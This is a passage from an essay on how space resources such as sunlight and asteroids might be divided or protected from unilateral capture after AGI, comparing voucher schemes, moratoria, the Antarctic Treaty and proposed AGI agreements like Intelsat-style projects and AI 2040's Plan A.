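The same is true in the example of the ten people. If the authority auctions all the claims and divides the proceeds equally, everyone ends up with the holdings in the table, because each person receives a tenth of the claims' value. If it keeps the proceeds, the richest person gets 91 per cent of space, the same as his share of the Earth's wealth. An auction can therefore be as equal as a free distribution of tradable claims, if everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds.

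In practice the timing would be different. A single-day auction in effect makes everybody sell at that day's price, when they may know very little about what they are giving up, whereas someone who holds a claim can wait. The authority could reduce this problem by selling in small batches over many years, or by selling temporary licences. American radio licences run for fixed terms, though holders can usually renew them. A similar 20-year licence to collect sunlight in a particular orbit would let industry start without deciding who owns the orbit for the next billion years.

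### Russia's vouchers

The critic cites Russia as historical evidence of what happens to tradable claims. From October 1992, the Russian government gave nearly 150 million citizens, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund, or sell it. The critic says that ordinary Russians mostly sold their vouchers cheaply, and that within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

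Conditions in Russia were close to those in the top row of the table. Inflation was wiping out savings, many families needed cash, and hardly anybody could tell what a Soviet factory would be worth in a market economy. Claims on space would be even harder to value.

But resale was only one cause. In most of the privatised companies, managers and workers used a special option to buy a majority of the shares on favourable terms, which left a minority for outsiders with vouchers. The most notorious transfers, in which a handful of bankers acquired large oil and metals companies, came through a scheme called loans for shares in 1995, after the vouchers had expired, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped them. Russia is good evidence that an equal start gives little protection to people who are poor, uninformed and unsure whether their rights will last. It is also evidence that insiders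 can bypass a fair distribution without buying anyone's share.

Poland pooled companies in funds, so people didn't have to choose a company, but they too could sell their vouchers early.

### Claims that nobody can sell

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that inequality would matter even if the poorest person owned a galaxy, because owning more could mean living longer. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and a mind that runs on a computer can turn more energy into more years of experience. Extra years of life may continue to be valuable well past the point where a bigger house stops making its owner happier. On this view, someone who sold all but one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as a neighbour who owned a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

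The argument is weaker within the solar system. One person's equal share of the Sun's output would power more than two thousand trillion minds as efficient as a human brain. Someone who sold all but a millionth of that share could still power two billion. A shortage of energy would not shorten that person's life while the Sun shines. The critic's comparison applies to the very distant future, when the stars are running out, or to people who want to support enormous numbers of other minds.

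A reader commenting on the post gave a reason that applies better to the solar system. The reader argued that property is power and that, beyond a certain point, people who have more use it to take from those who have less, whether by paying for favourable laws or by more brazen means. The critic agreed that this could happen, but was arguing that a permanent underclass would be bad even if the poor kept their property. Everyone in the solar system depends on the same star, so a few owners who controlled most of the collectors could do a lot of harm to the rest.

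The critic's first remedy is to make claims inalienable, so that a holder can never give them up. Holders could not sell their claims, use them as collateral, or lease them for a thousand years. American law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their future Social Security benefits, and some trusts prevent beneficiaries from transferring what they have yet to receive. The critic answers the objection that this would block trades that suit both sides by pointing out that people may not sell themselves into slavery either, even willingly. The critic also doubts that resources would lie idle, since almost everyone could find some use for a share, if only to mine it and send the output home.

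In the example, an inalienable claim would keep every person's share at 10 per cent whatever the price. But it is hard to decide what counts as a transfer. Very few people could build a solar collector, so most holders would need a contract with a company that can. If the company builds the collector in return for 99 per cent of the power for a century, the holder still formally owns the claim but has effectively sold nearly all of it. Limits on such contracts that are strict enough to prevent this might leave sunlight unused.

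A simpler version would work like Social Security, whose recipients cannot sign away future payments but may spend each one as they like after receiving it. A common operator could run the collectors and pay everyone an equal dividend forever. A rich person could buy other people's power this year but would have to buy it again next year.

That would protect income well, but it gives people much less than Drexler wanted. He favoured transferable ownership partly so that different groups could pursue different futures. People who wanted to build their own society among the asteroids would need actual resources, and they could use dividends to buy those only if someone were allowed to sell. The law could let people pool their claims and withdraw them later, but a group that had already built on its members' shares would find it hard to return them.

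The rules would also have to settle what happens to a claim when its holder dies. If children inherit claims, families with few children gradually accumulate more claims per person. If claims lapse and the authority divides them among the living, people gain by increasing their number of living allies.

### Keeping some back for later

The critic's other remedy is to leave most resources unallocated. The first 1,000 light-years could go to claimants now, even in proportion to existing wealth if that were politically necessary. A future competition or civic process would then assign each further shell of space, 1,000 light-years at a time. Repeated rounds would let people correct earlier mistakes, which they could not do after a single irreversible allocation. The supplement's instalments of 10 per cent are easier to apply to the solar system, because it has no useful series of shells. One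 tenth of the Sun's output is about 200 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the first generation would give up very little it could use.

The first reader to respond to this idea thought people could easily break it by copying themselves. Suppose a later round gives equal shares to everyone alive, and one of the ten people has made 90 copies of himself. He and his copies are now 91 of the 100 claimants, so they get 91 per cent of the new resources, the same share of the Earth that the richest person had in the earlier example. The reader added that someone could get the same result by having children very quickly and making sure, perhaps secretly, that they shared his aims. Another reader claimed that some people were already doing this openly.

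The critic accepted that this was a real problem and proposed counting all the copies of a person as one claimant. The critic also suggested that forcing children to share a parent's aims might violate the universal rights already in the epilogue. Neither answer seems complete. Two copies who have lived apart for a century have different memories and may want different things, so it would be odd to tell one of them that she is not a separate person. Someone could also make each copy slightly different, and the authority would then have to decide how much difference makes a new claimant. As for children, they often share their parents' views without being forced to.

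Drexler's rule avoids all this by fixing the list of claimants once. Staged release can also use a fixed list, with the same people or their heirs receiving each instalment. This still protects them from selling everything too early, and they gain nothing by copying themselves because copies must live on their original's share. But a fixed list gives people born later no claim of their own, and it can't correct a mistaken decision about whether digital minds count. A scheme that solves both problems has to decide in every round who is a separate person.

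Later rounds might also favour whoever did well in earlier ones, because people who can use their resources to make themselves more intelligent will have an advantage in any competition for the next shell. The critic asked for an adjustment to keep the rounds fair but didn't specify one. Another reader raised the case of people who refuse enhancement and stay as they are for a million years, which might be the best choice for them. Giving everybody an equal instalment would protect such people better than a contest would, but it would again reward making copies.

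Every version also works only as long as a ban on taking the unreleased resources holds. If the first recipients can use their 10 per cent to build an industry that takes the other 90, later generations will have nothing to divide.

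## Banning unilateral capture until later

Some writers would ban unilateral capture first and settle the shares later. MacAskill makes the main case for this in his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*. He wants to delay large-scale mining and settlement because he thinks people today lack the wisdom to know how space resources should be used. Such a moratorium would postpone both ownership and capture. Postponing ownership alone would achieve little, because a company that had already surrounded the Sun with collectors could use the Sun's energy without legal title.

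Waiting to capture space resources would sacrifice almost nothing over the very long run. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. The Sun should keep shining for about five billion years, so a 20-year moratorium would take up four billionths of that time. People who died during the moratorium would never benefit from those resources, but they would not lose much either, because Earth's own sunlight still allows about 14 doublings of energy use.

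### A lower ceiling

MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term would lower the level at which an industrial explosion stops by something like nine orders of magnitude. This is the difference between the sunlight that reaches the Earth and the Sun's total output, which is two billion times greater, or 31 doublings.

A moratorium on capturing space resources would limit how far industry can grow, but not necessarily how fast. If output doubled every year, the moratorium might make little difference for more than a decade, and one country could come to dominate the rest in that time. The benefit comes later, when the leader reaches the limit and others can catch up. The United States and China have almost the same land area, so if each could use only its own territory, they would end up with roughly similar amounts of sunlight, even if one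 reached the limit several years before the other. Without the moratorium, the first to run out of room at home could keep doubling its output by expanding into space.

The oceans are an obvious gap in this argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that an early leader could build solar farms in space and on the high seas to establish a presence that others would find hard to challenge. The high seas cover more than two fifths of the planet, so a leader shut out of space could still collect far more solar energy than its own land offers. It could also build fusion plants, which need no sunlight and whose waste heat would warm the whole planet. Without rules on both, a moratorium in space might just move the scramble for resources back to Earth.

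### From low orbit to other stars

MacAskill's options cover objects in orbit around the Earth, resources elsewhere in the solar system, and anything beyond it. A limit on objects in orbit would be fairly easy to check but economically costly. About 12,000 satellites were working in mid-2025, and 80,000 Hours reports that the number in orbit could reach 100,000 by the end of the decade. Leicht's *Escape Velocity* suggests that much of the computing capacity built in the 2030s could go into space, in which case a tight limit would soon obstruct the AI industry.

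Regulating Earth orbit would also protect very little sunlight. A disc reaching geostationary orbit, about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, would catch only 44 times as much sunlight as the Earth does, or a fifty-millionth of the Sun's output. The better reason to regulate orbit is that the industry that later captures the rest would probably start there.

For the solar system as a whole, MacAskill gives a sample rule in a footnote to the Forethought essay: no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output this century. The rule is simple, but a country could obey it and use 49 per cent of the output while everyone else was still on Earth. If the country's industry started by using as much sunlight as the Earth receives and doubled once a year, the rule would not affect it for 30 years. A limit on how far any country may get ahead of the next would suit the purpose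 better, although it would let the slowest party hold back everyone else.

MacAskill credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea that any new space law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, and claims to own anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such missions only after inspectors had verified that their purpose was scientific. MacAskill thinks an advocate could get the clause adopted without much resistance. One reason to agree, given by 80,000 Hours, is that governments care so little about gains in the distant future that they can easily be generous about other stars, and might use their votes to show goodwill. The same indifference might leave nobody willing to defend the clause later.

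A cap on solar power would not make the clause unnecessary, because launching one forbidden probe would take only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about 5.5×10^17 joules, ignoring losses. Humanity uses that much in about 15 hours, at Shulman's figure of 10^13 watts. Nobody could call the probe back unless its builders had made it respond to messages from Earth, as 80,000 Hours suggests. A Forethought proposal from August 2026 might delay all such probes until people had agreed on the rules that an AI aboard each one would enforce.

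### Bans, permits and norms

A ban is the strictest of MacAskill's options. With a permit system, negotiators would argue mostly about how many other countries had to approve. If every great power had a veto, any one of them could turn the system into a ban. If a simple majority were enough, a rich country might buy the votes it needed. Non-binding accords are quicker to agree on, and MacAskill thinks even decisions by the United States alone could set precedents for everyone else.

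Legal rules can matter even without a court to enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if exclusive grabs clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. When the law is ambiguous, a government reluctant to confront the leader has an excuse to wait, and the leader's industry may double several times in the meantime. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill therefore suggests working towards an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty prohibits de facto grabs, which would not require a new treaty. He also suggests designing another way to allocate resources, in case they become so valuable that the present arrangement breaks down.

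### A trigger at 1 per cent

Governments may find it easier to accept a restriction that does not yet constrain them. MacAskill's "if... then" agreements rely on this, since the parties would sign now but the limits would apply only once an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's.

If the Earth's economy does not grow, the 1 per cent trigger gives log2(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings of warning before the space economy matches it in size. Waiting for parity may be too late, however, because the space economy would match that of the United States, which is about a quarter of the world economy, after log2(25) ≈ 4.6 doublings.

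| Space economy doubles every | From 1% to a quarter of the Earth's economy | From 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 4.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Six months | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Three months | 14 months | 20 months |
| Month | Under 5 months | Under 7 months |

The intervals are longer if Earth's economy grows too. If it doubled every two years while the space economy doubled every year, the space economy would take about 13 years to catch up.

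Most of these intervals are short by the standards of diplomacy. The Antarctic Sun recounts that President Eisenhower invited countries to negotiate a treaty on Antarctica in May 1958, and that twelve of them signed one in December 1959, after nearly 18 months of preliminary talks. It took effect in June 1961, more than three years after the invitation, even though Antarctica had no mines. The parties would therefore need to agree and ratify the whole rule before the 1 per cent trigger was reached, so that reaching it would bring the rule into force without further negotiation. Economic statistics are also slow. If the space economy doubled every month, a figure published three months late would show 1 per cent when the true figure was 8 per cent.

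80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at around $70 billion. Together they come to about 0.3 per cent of the world economy, and by this count that share would only have to triple to reach the trigger. But nearly all of that money pays for things like satellite services, receivers and launches, so a boom in satellite broadband could set off a rule meant for Dyson swarms. A physical measure, such as the power collected or the tonnes of material processed off the Earth, would work better. The start of an intelligence explosion would be a worse trigger, because the AI company best placed to notice it might have the most to lose by reporting it.

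Any threshold also rewards whoever builds most before the world reaches it. If the rule froze capture at 1 per cent when one country owned all the off-world industry, that country would keep its monopoly until the freeze ended. The parties would have to decide in advance whether such a country could keep its plants or had to share them.

### Setting an end date

MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to be explicitly temporary, lapsing unless governments renew them after, say, 20 years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who held that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He also cites Intelsat, an American-led satellite project whose interim terms helped bring in other countries. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives another reason for time limits, which is that countries could use AGI to enforce a treaty indefinitely, so nobody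 could count on a bad one gradually falling into disuse.

MacAskill also suggests measuring the term in "subjective" time, so that the law would end after computers had done a certain amount of work. This would account for how much thinking had taken place, but the length in years would depend heavily on how fast computing capacity grew. For example, a moratorium might end once the world had done 1,000 times as much computing as it does in a year at today's rate. That would take about ten years if capacity doubled every year, but less than 14 months if it doubled every month, which would leave governments little time to agree on what comes next. Also requiring a minimum number of years would avoid this.

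In his Forethought essay on early deals, Moorhouse discusses a similar idea that he calls staged renegotiation. The initial agreement would cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties would promise to negotiate about the rest nearer the end of that period. This limits the damage from a mistake, especially if the leaders who sign don't fully understand or trust their AI advice. However, whichever side is stronger when the period ends can demand better terms.

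Moorhouse's example of two powers competing for 10,000 units can show how much this matters. Suppose they have even odds when they sign a moratorium, but by the time it ends one of them would have a 99 per cent chance of winning a race. Neither knows at the start which one it will be. If they then make a deal and divide the joint gain equally, the stronger gets about 9,560 units and the weaker about 440. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of either outcome is worth as much to each side as about 2,050 guaranteed units. If the stronger side takes the whole gain instead, the moratorium is worth only about 105 units to each, hardly more than the 100 that racing immediately would be worth. An equal split with no end date would be worth 5,000 to each.

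A known end date also encourages the parties to prepare for it. A ban on capture might not stop a country from building rockets and stockpiling collectors on Earth, ready to launch the day after the ban ends. Moorhouse warns that racing for a strong position before the talks could make the original deal unravel. MacAskill similarly worries that governments and companies might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal.

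### The Antarctic precedent

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica. Some of the claims overlapped, and neither superpower recognised any of them. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) put this dispute aside without settling it. Its central rule forbids countries from making new claims or enlarging old ones while the treaty is in force (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The claimants did not have to give up their claims, which made it easier for them to sign. The parties also agreed to keep their stations open to inspection at all times.

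Moorhouse adds that the treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. He thinks this arguably made the treaty feasible. The review clause may well have helped, but fear of disorder over rival national claims was probably a more pressing motive. Beck, who has written on the politics of the treaty, cites John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years. Heap named "fear of chaos" over the claims as a principal reason for the treaty. Governments have less reason for such fear in space, where there is no comparable set of national claims yet.

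The Antarctic Treaty's review clause was weaker than an expiry date. After 30 years, any of the countries with decision-making rights could call a review conference, but if none did, the treaty continued. Still, the foreword to a study by Klotz warned that the treaty could face major revision, or possibly even elimination, in 1991, and urged the United States to review its interests beforehand. Governments had spent much of the 1980s negotiating a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but it collapsed when Australia and France turned against it. In 1991 no country called a review conference, and the parties instead agreed to the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining.

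The Conversation's *The Antarctic Treaty is turning 60 years old* notes that the Antarctic ban could come up for review in 2048, and reports speculation that China may exploit weaknesses in the treaty system to get at the continent's resources.

The Antarctic record suggests that an agreement can survive having a distant review date, and that countries will set aside their claims to resources that nobody can yet exploit. The second point is a good argument for acting early in space. The record is much weaker evidence that countries would still refrain once the resources became profitable, because nobody has yet found a way to mine profitably under the Antarctic ice.

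### Who has to agree

80,000 Hours warns that serious delays sometimes require more multilateral agreement than is feasible. Companies want a share of a growing industry, and governments want reconnaissance satellites and fear that a rival will dominate space. Some Americans also see rule-making as part of the competition. An article in The Space Review argues that the United States should establish norms through its 2015 law and the Artemis Accords, and that leaving the rules to Russia and China would be a dereliction of duty. A government with this view might see a moratorium as giving up its lead.

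MacAskill is more hopeful about slowing growth by agreement. He thinks that most decision-makers, including the leaders of the United States and China, would find an economy that doubled every six months deeply destabilising, and that those in power have little reason to gamble on a new world order. Factories and power stations are also easier to observe and slower to build than software. The United States could limit how much generating capacity it adds each year, and China could respond with a similar limit, with each country complying as long as the other did. The same approach could work for solar collectors in space. This approach is most convincing for the early steps, when a single breach would gain a country little. Fear of retaliation would be a weaker deterrent near the point where one more year of growth could decide the contest.

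At first, the agreement might need to include only the few countries able to build industry in space. But others would eventually gain that ability, and they would not feel bound by an agreement they had no part in. Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe between them in 1494, but the English, French and Dutch largely ignored the arrangement once they had the ships to do so. In an industrial explosion, the next countries might be able to build in space only a few years after the first.

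### Room for small uses

A total ban would stop astronauts from melting lunar ice for water or fuel, and few of the countries that have signed the Artemis Accords would agree to that. MacAskill wants norms for small-scale uses that would still work well at large scale. The obvious approach is to exempt small quantities, for example up to 1,000 tonnes a year.

An annual allowance for each plant would be enough for a research base, but it would not restrain machines that can build copies of themselves. If one plant processed 1,000 tonnes a year and the number of plants doubled every year, they would be processing about a billion tonnes a year after 20 years, or after 20 months if the number doubled monthly. The limit would therefore have to apply to everything a country and its companies did in space, and self-copying factories would probably need permission from the start. Data centres in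 orbit are harder to classify, because they use sunlight and orbital space without mining anything or claiming territory.

### If the later talks fail

When negotiations over property on Earth fail, people usually keep what they already own. Nobody owns the resources of the solar system, so negotiations over them have no such default. A moratorium would need a rule for what happens if the parties cannot agree on a permanent system, and that rule could settle much of the allocation the moratorium was meant to postpone.

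Suppose the same two powers negotiate when the leader would have a 99 per cent chance of winning a race. If the moratorium lapses when talks fail, the leader can insist on at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units. If it continues and both sides obey it, neither gets anything from space without the other's consent, and an even split becomes plausible again. If each side instead automatically receives half when talks fail, neither has to accept less than 5,000 units, so they have in effect already agreed on the shares. A country that expects to lead will want the moratorium to lapse, and one that expects to fall behind will want it to continue. They are most likely to agree on a fallback before either knows whether it will lead, so they would still be deciding much of the ownership question early.

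The Madrid Protocol offers a model for a moratorium that continues by default. Its ban on mining stays in place unless a binding system for regulating mining is already in force. A country can eventually leave if an amendment adopted by the parties hasn't taken effect within three years, but it must give two years' notice. In space, a notice period would give others time to respond, provided the departing country obeyed the ban until the period ended.

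A moratorium that continues by default also favours whoever can wait longest. A government satisfied with what it has on Earth can keep refusing to settle until the others offer it better terms, and a ruler who expects to live for centuries can outwait many successive elected presidents.

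## Writing space into an agreement on AGI

A treaty about space alone gives governments little to trade. If one of them is content with what it has on Earth, the others can offer it only a larger share of space resources it doesn't need yet. An agreement on AGI would give them more to bargain with. The states and companies that would race to build AGI are mostly the ones that would race to industrialise space, because they would use the AI and robots from the first race in the second. A country that is behind could therefore give up its own attempt at AGI in return for a guaranteed share of the space resources that the leader's technology makes accessible.

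The leader has a reason to offer a share of the resources to a country that is behind, because that country can still steal model weights (the files that hold a trained AI's abilities), skip safety work to catch up, or attack data centres. A small share might also be enough to secure its restraint. In Moorhouse's example, a rival with a 20 per cent chance of winning should accept 10 of the 10,000 units, a thousandth of the total. The harder part would be getting a great power to admit that its chances are that poor.

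Several proposed agreements on AGI could include such an exchange, but their designers have so far left the space clause mostly unwritten.

### A one-month convention

Under one plan, presented as work in progress, the United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month once an intelligence explosion looked close. A panel of leading experts would declare when that point had come, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic data. Ideally they would do so before AI could cause a catastrophe, and before one country was so far ahead that it could ignore other countries' threats to withhold equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons.

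The United States would use the month to host a convention to draft a series of treaties. Any country that verifiably paused its frontier work and refrained from theft and other aggression could send delegates. Delegates could advise, but the plan's author expects the United States to keep the final say, and compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the Americans wrote almost entirely.

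One of the ten items on the suggested agenda is the governance of newly valuable space resources, with solar power as the only example. Another item covers resources on Earth, including deuterium for fusion and the surface of the oceans for solar farms, so the same meeting could deal with the high seas, which a moratorium in space alone would not cover. The author also suggests that delegates might restrict grabs for space resources to postpone lock-in. The plan leaves open who would get what, whether states or people would hold the claims, and how many countries would have to ratify the result.

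A month is very little time for this. If the delegates gave every item equal attention, space would get three days, whereas the preliminary talks on Antarctica alone took nearly 18 months. The author argues that AI advisers would speed up the work and that most of the drafting would happen beforehand, as it often does when a new country writes a constitution. That may be right about drafting, but ratification is slower. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and AI advice would not obviously secure those votes sooner.

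One objection is that the leader could gain far more power by carrying on than by pausing. The author replies that a pause would make theft, cuts in the supply of chips and pre-emptive attacks less likely, and that political leaders would be nervous about an explosion that might remove them from power. The plan also assumes that the United States is more than a month ahead and that the explosion takes months or a few years. If it took only weeks, the balance of power might change before the delegates arrived.

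One reader objected that most world leaders don't believe in an intelligence explosion and would see the convention as a waste of time. But the reader added that disbelief might lead some countries to make larger concessions, because they wouldn't expect to have to honour them. This seems especially true of space. A minister who thinks a Dyson swarm is science fiction might give up most of one in exchange for very little. However, a successor who had to give up real collectors might feel much less bound by the agreement.

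### Equity in a joint project

Countries could also build AGI together and write the terms for everyone else into the project's founding treaty. The usual model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to build the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* traces Intelsat's creation to the American government's wish for a victory in the space race and in its wider struggle with the Soviet Union for public support.

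The partners began with interim agreements. They started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and these came into force four years later, as *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recounts. The junior partners benefited from the wait, since the company representing the United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes and the definitive agreement capped each member at 40 per cent.

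Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Other countries, including China, could buy in. The treaty would be interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

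Countries that stayed out could still be "in good standing" if they trained no AI using more than a set amount of computing without permission and committed no cyberattacks or other aggression against members. They would get part of the profits, access to some of the AI, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". Countries that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade.

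This is the plainest form of the exchange of restraint for a share. However, the draft treaty does not mention space. "Newly-valuable resources" could mean deuterium or ocean surface. Reading the phrase to include asteroids and sunlight is an inference, though a natural one, since the plan for a one-month convention uses almost the same words about space. The draft also doesn't define a fair share or specify who would determine it.

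The voting rules suggest that the United States could decide alone what counted as a fair share. It would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and all countries in good standing 10 per cent. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes are proportional to equity, and a simple majority is enough for everything except a list of major decisions, which need two thirds. Dividing resources is not on that list. Declaring that a country is no longer in good standing is, so the United States would need other votes to do that.

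Even that safeguard could fail, because companies get no votes for the equity they buy. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two thirds. Forethought's main proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

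Suppose the project divided space in the same proportions as equity, which Forethought does not propose. Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would be split equally among them and half according to population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get a little under 0.9 per cent if it stayed outside the project, or about 89 of Moorhouse's 10,000 units. It should accept this share instead of racing if it puts its own chance of winning below about 49 per cent with logarithmic utility, or below about 9 per cent with square-root utility. A rival confident of winning would want a much larger share.

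The formula would also treat individuals very unequally. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would receive roughly 4,000 times as much per person as India, because the formula includes an equal payment to each country regardless of population.

The timetable is a bigger problem. Intelsat's partners could spend nine years under interim terms because a few communications satellites did not change which country was strongest. After AGI, industry could grow 32-fold in five years if it doubled every year, or about a million-fold if it doubled every three months. Much of the capture of space could take place under the interim terms, which the United States would have shaped to suit itself. A clause forbidding capture until the definitive agreement took effect would remove this problem, but the draft does not include one.

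### Plan A's treaty

Plan A is what the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists its six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments begin by declaring where their AI chips are. They take joint control of the supply of new ones and move nearly all the chips into data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports the proposal's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Meanwhile, the whole world stops training new models.

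After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms but keep their model weights private. The two governments raise the permitted level of ability together and stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. If either government dislikes what a company is doing, the two discuss it and may agree on a ban.

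*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a severe penalty for leaving the agreement. Under the plan, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. If the agreement collapses, each government is supposed to destroy its computers before the other can take them. Other countries join as observers with little voting power, in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

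None of these treaty terms allocates space resources or settles who may capture them. The tickets for individuals appear in the epilogue and the supplement on space governance, which cover the period after superintelligence arrives.

One rule might still restrain capture. The parties confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let production of robots and computers grow no more than fourfold a year. Read literally, this would forbid a robot factory on the Moon until both sides agreed to create a zone there. That is an inference, since the rule is meant to prevent another arms race and keep dangerous technology under watch.

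The growth limit alone would not hold industry back for long. An industry that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth would need 31 doublings to use the Sun's whole output. Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year, so this could in principle take 15 and a half years. The authors expect American output to grow much more slowly, at about 80 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take roughly 37 years.

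The agreement might not survive either period. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the agreement would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 15 and a half years without collapse or serious impairment. Negotiators who add a space clause would be wise to make it binding even if the rest of the treaty fails.

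### Owning the companies instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes an arrangement that needs no new treaty organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, with strong corporate governance and shares open to investors around the world. He thinks this has practical advantages over an Intelsat for AGI or a government project like the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI comes soon, because companies and shareholders already exist.

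Extending his model to space is an inference. If an AGI company, or a firm it owned, captured energy in the solar system, its shareholders would own part of the proceeds without anyone having to allocate the Sun. Even a $100 stake in a company worth $1 trillion, or one ten-billionth of it, could become enormous. If the company ended up with 1 per cent of the Sun's output and had issued no new shares, that stake would correspond to well over ten times humanity's present energy use.

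Foreign shareholders might also lose interest in sabotage. A Chinese pension fund with a large stake in an American laboratory would have a reason to want the laboratory to succeed. But the American government already reviews foreign purchases of sensitive companies and can block them, and it would probably become stricter as AGI approached. Foreign investors would also depend on that government to honor their shares once the shares were worth more than the rest of the world economy.

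Shares spread wealth only among people who can afford to buy them. If the ten people in the earlier example each invested the same fraction of their wealth, the richest would own 91 per cent of the company, and so 91 per cent of whatever it captured. Many people alive today own no shares at all. A government or charity could buy some on their behalf, but it would then need a rule for dividing them, which raises the allocation problem again. Investors would also have no more right to take apart an asteroid than the company itself, so the model does not settle who may capture space resources, a question the Outer Space Treaty leaves open.

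### How much can one agreement carry?

The Plan A team moved their discussion of space into a supplement because they feared it would put off readers in Washington. In the forum thread, one reader thought much of the main scenario was still too "out there" to persuade policymakers. The fear seems justified for a treaty too, since opponents can present its strangest clause as typical of the whole.

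Even the more ordinary parts of an agreement would be hard to negotiate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that the limit on robots would be the hardest because there is no obvious formula that both sides would accept. Space has the same problem, with more at stake, since each government could call the formula it prefers fair. An equal division would give the United States and China half each of their joint share, a division by population would give China about 80 per cent, and a division by the present size of their economies would give the United States about 60 per cent.

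The review proposes leaving the limit on robots out of the main agreement and settling it a year or two later. Negotiators could do the same with space. The delay would do little harm unless either side's prospects changed in the meantime, in which case the powers would lose much of what they could gain by dividing resources while neither knows who will win.

The designer of the one-month convention prefers to negotiate everything together. Space, digital minds and new weapons are likely to become urgent at about the same time, and a rule about one could undermine a rule about another. For instance, a generous allocation of sunlight would weaken a limit on computing power if the recipients could use the energy to run computers where inspectors couldn't reach them.

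An agreement on AGI might include space without overloading the talks by following the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and needed only a few words to cover space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A ban takes much less drafting than a division of shares, so an agreement on AGI could more easily include a short moratorium on unilateral capture of space resources than a full allocation.

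### Countries outside the agreement

Under the law of treaties, an agreement does not bind a state that has not consented to it. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies. A country left out of an AGI agreement could likewise reject its rules on space and try to build its own industry there.

The best reply to the objection is that it would need advanced AI to do so. Astral Codex Ten argues that including other countries in Plan A isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI while the United States and China control the supply of chips. The Intelsat-style project would use trade in the same way. But the same post warns that AI which needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university's computers. Outsiders would then follow the agreement only if they had come to like its terms, which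 is a practical reason to promise them a worthwhile share.

### Counting votes by strength

A critic of *AI 2040* argues that Plan A is only half of an agreement, because it specifies in detail how the parties would watch each other and could destroy each other's computers, but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach a compromise. In general, a practice becomes illegal if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe.

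The critic objects that agreements between equals are supposed to replace this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, exists so that outcomes can differ from what raw power would produce. The critic also suspects that the gap exists because any voting rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable in Beijing, and vice versa. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had considered adding more structure and would gladly adopt any better procedure that somebody proposed. The author added that muddling through case by case, with full knowledge of each other's research, would still be a large improvement on the present.

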